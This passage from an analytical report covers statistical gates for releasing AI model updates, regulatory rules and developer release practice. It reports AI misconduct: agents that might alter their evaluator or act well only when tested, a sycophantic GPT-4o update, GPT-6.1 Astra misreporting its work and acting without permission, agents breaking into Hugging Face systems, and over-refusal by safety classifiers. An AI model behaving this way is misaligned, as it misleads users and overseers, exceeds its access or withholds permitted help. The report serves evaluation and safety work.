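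In Lonkar's simulations, harmful updates lowered the true score by 10 points, and the judge overstated the new version's score by 25. The gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten candidates without the correction, and in none with it. But when the calibration sample was unrepresentative, showing a bias of 5 points instead of 25, the corrected gate accepted at least one harmful update in all 3,000 series.

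The method needs very large samples. With three measures and a true effect 10 points better than the threshold, Lonkar's formula requires about 17,000 test observations and 68,000 calibration observations per measure for the first update. An image classifier with trustworthy labels would not need the calibration observations, but it could still need many test images. In the earlier worked example, with a true clean loss of 1.5 points and a tolerance of 2, the formula requires about 1.6 million images to test clean accuracy if there is one primary and one protected measure. The ordinary non-inferiority test needed 16,000, though with a lower chance of passing and no lifetime guarantee. Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and Lonkar notes that other bounds could be tighter.

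### How TRUST tests an update

TRUST is a non-inferiority test designed for repeated use. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the candidate's average score and the current version's. The null hypothesis, which the data have to refute before the gate accepts the candidate, is

$$\Delta \le -\tau.$$

Gao and colleagues set the tolerance $\tau$ to 10 points in their main experiments.

The gate gives both versions the same questions, one at a time, and keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. For each question it sets $Y$ to 1 if the candidate wins, to ½ for a tie and to 0 for a regression, with values in between for partial credit. A candidate that was exactly 10 points worse would have an average $Y$ of 0.45. After each question, the gate multiplies the evidence score by

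$$1 + \eta\,\frac{Y - 0.45}{0.45},$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly a single result counts. With $\eta = 0.5$, a win multiplies the score by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a regression by 0.5. Ties help the candidate slightly because they are evidence against a 10-point loss.

The score works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the null hypothesis is false. If the candidate is at least 10 points worse, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected winnings never exceed the initial stake of 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. For an error level $\alpha$, the gate therefore accepts a candidate as soon as its score reaches $1/\alpha$, and stopping early does not raise the error rate. TRUST averages four such scores, with $\eta$ between 0.1 and 0.75, which avoids having to guess the best value.

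### How TRUST spends its error budget

TRUST limits what Gao and colleagues call the false evolution rate. This is the expected share of accepted updates that lose at least the tolerance:

$$\mathrm{FER} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{accepted updates with a loss of } \tau \text{ or more}}{\text{all accepted updates}}\right].$$

(If the gate accepts nothing, the share counts as zero.) The developer sets an upper limit $q$ for this rate, and each round gets the error level

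$$\alpha_t = \rho_t\,B_t\,(R_{t-1}+1),$$

up to a fixed maximum. $B_t$ is the budget left from $q$, $\rho_t$ is the fraction of it to spend in this round, and $R_{t-1}$ is the number of updates accepted so far. The test then uses up $\alpha_t/(R_{t-1}+1)$ of the budget.

In the experiments, $q$ was 30% and there were 30 rounds. If every round spends an equal part of that 30%, the first test has an error level of 1%. After four accepted updates the level rises to 5%, although each test still uses only 1 of the 30 percentage points in the budget. The level can rise because one bad update among five accepted ones is a smaller share than one out of one. The SGM can't raise its level this way, because it counts any single mistake as a failure.

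At an error level of 1%, TRUST accepts an update only if its evidence score reaches 100. The first round has 40 questions, and a candidate that ties on the rest needs at least five wins to pass. A candidate that tied with the current version on all 40 would score only about 9. The edit that the greedy gate wrongly accepted, with four wins and two regressions, would score about 7 even if its partial gains counted as full wins. So although TRUST formally allows a 10-point loss, with so few questions it accepts early updates only if they show a clear improvement.

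A language model can adjust each round's budget by reading the proposal and the history before the test and assigning more to edits it considers promising. The limit on the false evolution rate holds even if the model judges badly. In one of the six settings, the final score was 44.9% with this guidance and 43.8% without it, a difference no larger than the standard errors.

### The correction for reused questions

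TRUST draws its questions from a pool of 200 that it reuses every round. The proposer learns from the results, so later candidates may look better on old questions than on new ones. To compensate, the gate raises the value of 0.45 in the evidence formula to

$$0.45 + \zeta\beta,$$

where $\zeta$ is the probability that the next question has already appeared in an earlier round and $\beta$ is the size of the correction. Gao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. When every question is old, a candidate has to rule out a loss of 8 points instead of 10.

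The guarantee assumes that reuse makes an unacceptable update look at most 2 points better than that 10-point limit. This may be too optimistic. In the experiment with 20 questions, the validation and test scores drifted almost 27 points apart, though over many edits and with far heavier reuse. Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the right correction from data. In one setting, removing the correction raised the share of accepted updates that failed to improve the test score from 10% to 23%. Tripling it reduced this share to zero but lowered the final gain from 11.6 points to 7.1. The differences between these shares are uncertain because each figure averages only five runs with few accepted updates.

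### What the experiments found

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other gates on two sets of reading questions and one of programming problems, each with two language models. Every agent started with deliberate flaws, such as an instruction to answer with the first title in the text, so there was a lot to improve. These are averages over the six settings, measured on 300 separate test questions:

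| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that did not improve (%) | Improving updates accepted (%) | Largest fall in score along the way (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 4.96 |
| PACE, which tests each candidate separately | 22.4 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 0.01 |
| SGM with Hoeffding's inequality | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8 | 14.3 | 0.05 |

Of the updates the greedy gate accepted, 45.59% were inferior, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. "Inferior" here includes ties, so this measure is stricter than the false evolution rate, which counts only losses of at least 10 points. PACE did better than TRUST on this measure without any budget across rounds, so most of the improvement over the greedy gate probably comes from using a proper test. TRUST's advantage over PACE is that it accepts more good updates.

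The final gain was only 1.2 points higher than with the greedy gate, which accepted many bad updates but also far more good ones. When most proposals are good and mistakes are easy to repair, a greedy gate can do almost as well. For a security update, one bad version in service may do lasting damage, so the smaller falls in score matter more.

The comparison puts the SGM at a disadvantage because, with 40 questions, Hoeffding's inequality requires a measured gain of 32 points to accept an update in the first round and 47 in the tenth. Wu and colleagues also describe a betting score, like the one in TRUST, that would probably have accepted more updates.

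TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With these settings, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more each, and an update that lost 9 points would not count as an error. The gate compares each update only with the current version, so such losses could also accumulate through bio-creep. With so little data, a stricter tolerance leads to smaller gains. In the setting where Gao and colleagues varied it, a 5-point tolerance reduced the final gain from 11.6 to 4.9 points, and at zero the gate accepted nothing.

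For adversarial training, a developer would need a smaller tolerance and many more test inputs. In the worked example with a 2-point tolerance, the evidence score would grow by only about 0.02% per image on average, even with the best choice of $\eta$, so reaching 100 would typically take about 24,000 fresh images. Testing on that many inputs is practical for a classifier, but AgentDojo has only 97 tasks.

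### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to the kind of inputs that the gate sampled. In the SGM's ImageNet experiment, it covered only a fixed pool of 49,968 images. If an agent passes the gate on office tasks and then moves to banking, the developer needs new evidence. The developer also needs it if the share of attacked inputs changes, because a score that mixes clean and attacked inputs depends on that share.

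It also covers only what the developer measured. An agent could keep its average score but start leaking passwords once in ten thousand tasks. Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for rare disasters, since an average hides them. Lonkar also recommends a trial release to a small part of the traffic after the gate. If the trial goes badly, the developer can restore the old version but cannot take back emails the agent has sent.

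Passing one trained model does not certify the training procedure that produced it. Wu and colleagues distinguish the two because the next run may start from different random weights or use the data in another order. To certify a procedure, a developer would have to treat each pair of complete training runs as one observation. Even a simple sign test at the 5% level would need at least five pairs, all favouring the new procedure. This matters for adversarial training because developers may repeat it whenever a new attack appears, and each retrained model is a new candidate even if the code has not changed.

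Attackers can respond to the update after its release. All five designs estimate an average over a stated set of tasks, but an attacker who searches for weaknesses does not pick inputs at random from that set. More test data would make the robustness estimate more precise, but only for the attacks in the test. Meta-SecAlign, for example, stopped nearly all fixed attacks but gave little protection against a persistent attacker.

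The hardest case is an agent that can influence or recognise its test. The SGM's guarantee holds only if the agent cannot change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. If an edit could alter any of these, the agent might pass without improving. SEA lets the agent write its own tests for software repairs and keeps only the tests that fail on the original code, but it uses separate hidden tests for the final measurement.

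Such barriers do not stop an agent from behaving well only when it notices that it is being tested. Its scores could then accurately measure its behaviour in the test but be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. A larger sample would not help, because every observation would come from the same test conditions. None of the five evaluations included an agent that behaved this way. A developer could make the test more like real use and keep monitoring after release, but the statistical guarantee would still depend on the assumption that the agent behaves the same way in testing and in use.

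## What do regulators and AI developers require before an update is released?

US and EU regulators set no fixed limit on how much accuracy a model may lose because of a defence. The closest US equivalent is a plan for medical software, in which the manufacturer states in advance what an update has to achieve. Among AI developers, Anthropic comes closest to a numerical limit, because its researchers tune their safety filters to flag a set share of ordinary conversations. OpenAI relies mostly on its reviewers' judgement.

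| Rule or practice | Numerical limit fixed in advance? | Reference for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US change control plans for medical AI | Possibly; each plan has its own criteria | Depends on the plan |
| EU AI Act | No; accuracy must be "appropriate" | Accuracy declared in the instructions for use |
| NIST's advice on AI security | No | None |
| OpenAI's release reviews | No; reviewers judge the evidence | The previous model, in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra |
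| Anthropic's safety filters | Yes; in experiments, 0.1% of a fixed set of conversations | The same model without the filters |

### Change control plans for medical AI

A manufacturer that changes a medical device often has to apply to the FDA again. This is awkward for AI, because developers may want to retrain a model many times. The FDA therefore also accepts a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates before anyone has made them. Its current advice is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain:

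- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed updates without a new application, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The manufacturer has to follow the plan's steps for data, training, testing, labelling and cybersecurity. It has to apply again for any change that is not in the plan or does not meet the plan's acceptance criteria.

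Suppose a manufacturer sells software that finds tumours in scans and wants to retrain it whenever someone discovers a new attack. The plan could list this retraining as a permitted change, name the test data, and require a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of 2 points for sensitivity. If a retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA. If the upper bound on the loss is 2.8 points, the manufacturer has to keep the old model or file a new application, and the FDA might still accept the loss because of the added security. (Using a plan for adversarial training in this way is an inference.)

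This closely resembles Zhang and colleagues' release test. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but an authorized plan becomes part of the device's official description, so the manufacturer can't relax a criterion after a bad result. How much this protects against harmful updates depends on the criteria. Two manufacturers could get approval for different tolerances, and a plan that compares each update only with the last one would allow bio-creep, in which small losses accumulate over successive updates.

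### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article sets no numerical thresholds, but the Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring these qualities. The fifth paragraph, which DATUREX (2024) reproduces, requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

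Providers, the companies that place these systems on the market, therefore have to consider both accuracy and robustness, but have no rule for trading one against the other. They also have to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If a provider has declared 95% and adversarial training lowers accuracy to 91%, the declaration is out of date. The provider presumably has to correct it, but the correction doesn't establish that 91% is an appropriate level of accuracy.

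The Act has its own version of a change control plan. A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment before it reaches the market, and again after a "substantial modification". The full text of the law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (AGORA, 2024), defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A provider that expects to repeat adversarial training would do well to describe it in the first assessment, along with the accuracy losses it considers acceptable.

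After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The purpose is to check that the system continues to comply, according to SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024). This monitoring could catch a slow decline over many updates, even if the drop from each one was too small to notice.

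Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, to these dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

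Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists Article 72 as applicable to some of the product systems since 2 August 2026. But it is unclear what providers would monitor before 2028, because the requirements they have to check and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until then.

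Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage some useful security work. For example, the provider of an old recruitment system might avoid a thorough defensive redesign because it would bring the whole system under the Act.

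### NIST's argument for constant updating

The FDA and the EU both require an assessment before release. NIST, the US government's standards institute, argues that a single approval is not enough for AI security. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that stop a model from, for example, giving instructions for making a weapon.

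The proof, from Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Take a prompt $x$ that the developer's policy forbids, and a number $n$, and consider the statement

$$T_n(x):\ \text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits.}$$

Only finitely many programs have up to $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many of them.

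Suppose a checker could verify a proof of $T_n(x)$ for some prompt $x$. A simple program could go through all prompts and all proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program must contain $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, plus a fixed amount of code. If $n$ is a billion, that is 30 bits plus the fixed code, far less than a billion bits. So a short program outputs $x$, which contradicts $T_n(x)$. The checker can therefore never verify any of these statements for large $n$, although infinitely many of them are true.

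Vassilev's inference that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy is questionable. The statements that the checker cannot verify are about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A filter that blocks every prompt also stops every attack. Such a filter is useless, but usefulness is not part of the proof, so the proof cannot show that robustness and usefulness conflict.

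The practical case for NIST's advice is stronger than the proof. Nobody can test every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of only 20 items, and real models accept much longer ones. Attackers can also disguise a request as a poem, a role-play or a picture made of text characters. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show how to find successful attacks, so defenders can still make them harder to find.

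NIST recommends using red teams to search constantly for new attacks, continuously updating defenses against the attacks they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

A developer who follows this advice will release defensive updates far more often, and each one could add needless refusals. NIST's announcement sets no limit on such refusals, so the developer would need a separate release test for ordinary use. That test would compare each update with the same fixed reference and limit the total errors allowed across the whole series of updates.

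### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the release process.

The update had done well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

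A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. The A/B test also used such ratings, so it may have favored the same fault that training had encouraged. The update could have passed a strict non-inferiority test on user approval and still been harmful.

The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A developer who tests each change separately therefore also needs to test the combined model.

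Keeping the old version available limited the damage. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night, and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the measured results look good. Such a veto makes release decisions less predictable, but it can't approve a model that fails the tests.

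### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI has since made its process stricter. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The process that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out in November has three stages, and a model needs to pass a safety review to move to the next:

1. **Research.** The model trains and runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no live internet access.
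2. **Internal deployment.** OpenAI's staff use the model for practical work. It may then have access to the internet, company messages and code, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026.
3. **External deployment.** People and organizations outside OpenAI can use the model.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on the sandbox and monitoring for protection, because it can't yet be confident that the model will behave well. Later it relies more on the model's own alignment (how reliably it does what people want) and on controls in the surrounding software.

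OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include risks that nobody knows how to measure precisely, which a gate with a fixed tolerance would leave out. But two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the argument is convincing. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

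In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI kept the base model and hoped to train it further to make later versions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal article on the decision, for which the newspaper interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

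The test compared the update with the model already in use, not with an undefended version, so it did not measure how much a defence had reduced performance. But the case shows that OpenAI will now stop a release because of a model's behaviour, which it failed to do with GPT-4o.

OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organizations examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Its work might catch the next problem that existing tests don't measure.

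### Refusals with and without Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published a direct comparison of a model with and without a defence called constitutional classifiers. These are filters that monitor conversations and block those about topics such as making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written description of what is and isn't allowed. The classifiers are separate from the model, so using them is not adversarial training, but they have a similar drawback because they sometimes block harmless requests.

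In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the filters on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filters than without them, a difference of 19 conversations. If the filters only add refusals, the upper bound on the increase is about 0.52 points. The filters would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a 1-point tolerance but narrowly fail one with a half-point tolerance.

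Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a newer system. A probe, which is a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks every conversation. It sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month on real traffic and compared it with earlier designs:

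| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic (%) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Single classifier that sees the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

A vulnerability counted as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

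Cunningham and colleagues present the 0.05% as a large improvement on the earlier 0.38%. But their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement does not come from the new design. The two figures were also measured differently. The 0.38 points are the difference in refusal rate between a model with and without filters, while the 0.05% is the share of queries that the new filter flagged. Some of those queries may have been real attacks, or requests that the model would have refused anyway, so the loss for ordinary users is probably below 0.05%.

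The gain in security is less certain than the saving in computation. Testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could be as high as 0.024 per thousand, above the 0.019 measured for the previous generation. Specialists outside the main test programme also broke the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

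In most of these experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared how well the classifiers stopped attacks. Because a model without a classifier flags nothing, 0.1% is the increase they allow over an undefended model. This reverses the order of a release test, since the researchers fix the flag rate first and then look for the most robust system at that rate. They give no reason for choosing 0.1% and allow no margin for chance variation.

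The refusals may also mostly affect a few users. If 2% of queries were about chemistry or biology, and all the flags were on those queries, an overall flag rate of 0.05% would mean that 2.5% of them were flagged. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

This drew public complaints when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the company had said that the safeguards would send users to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions. An immunologist reported that standard cancer terminology triggered them. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a writer for Understanding AI reported that the question "What is protein?" also triggered them, though it worked normally soon afterwards.

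The 5% limit is a hundred times the 0.05% for the earlier filters, but a session can contain many queries, a weaker answer is better than none, and Fable's safeguards also cover hacking. Without safeguards, Fable 5 would be as good at hacking as a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. By the break-even formula, that ability could justify stricter filters, though Anthropic did not present the 5% limit as the result of such a calculation.

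Anthropic had also planned to give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing rival models, without telling them. Critics objected that this would prevent researchers from benchmarking the model properly. Anthropic soon changed the plan and now tells these users when they are getting the weaker model.
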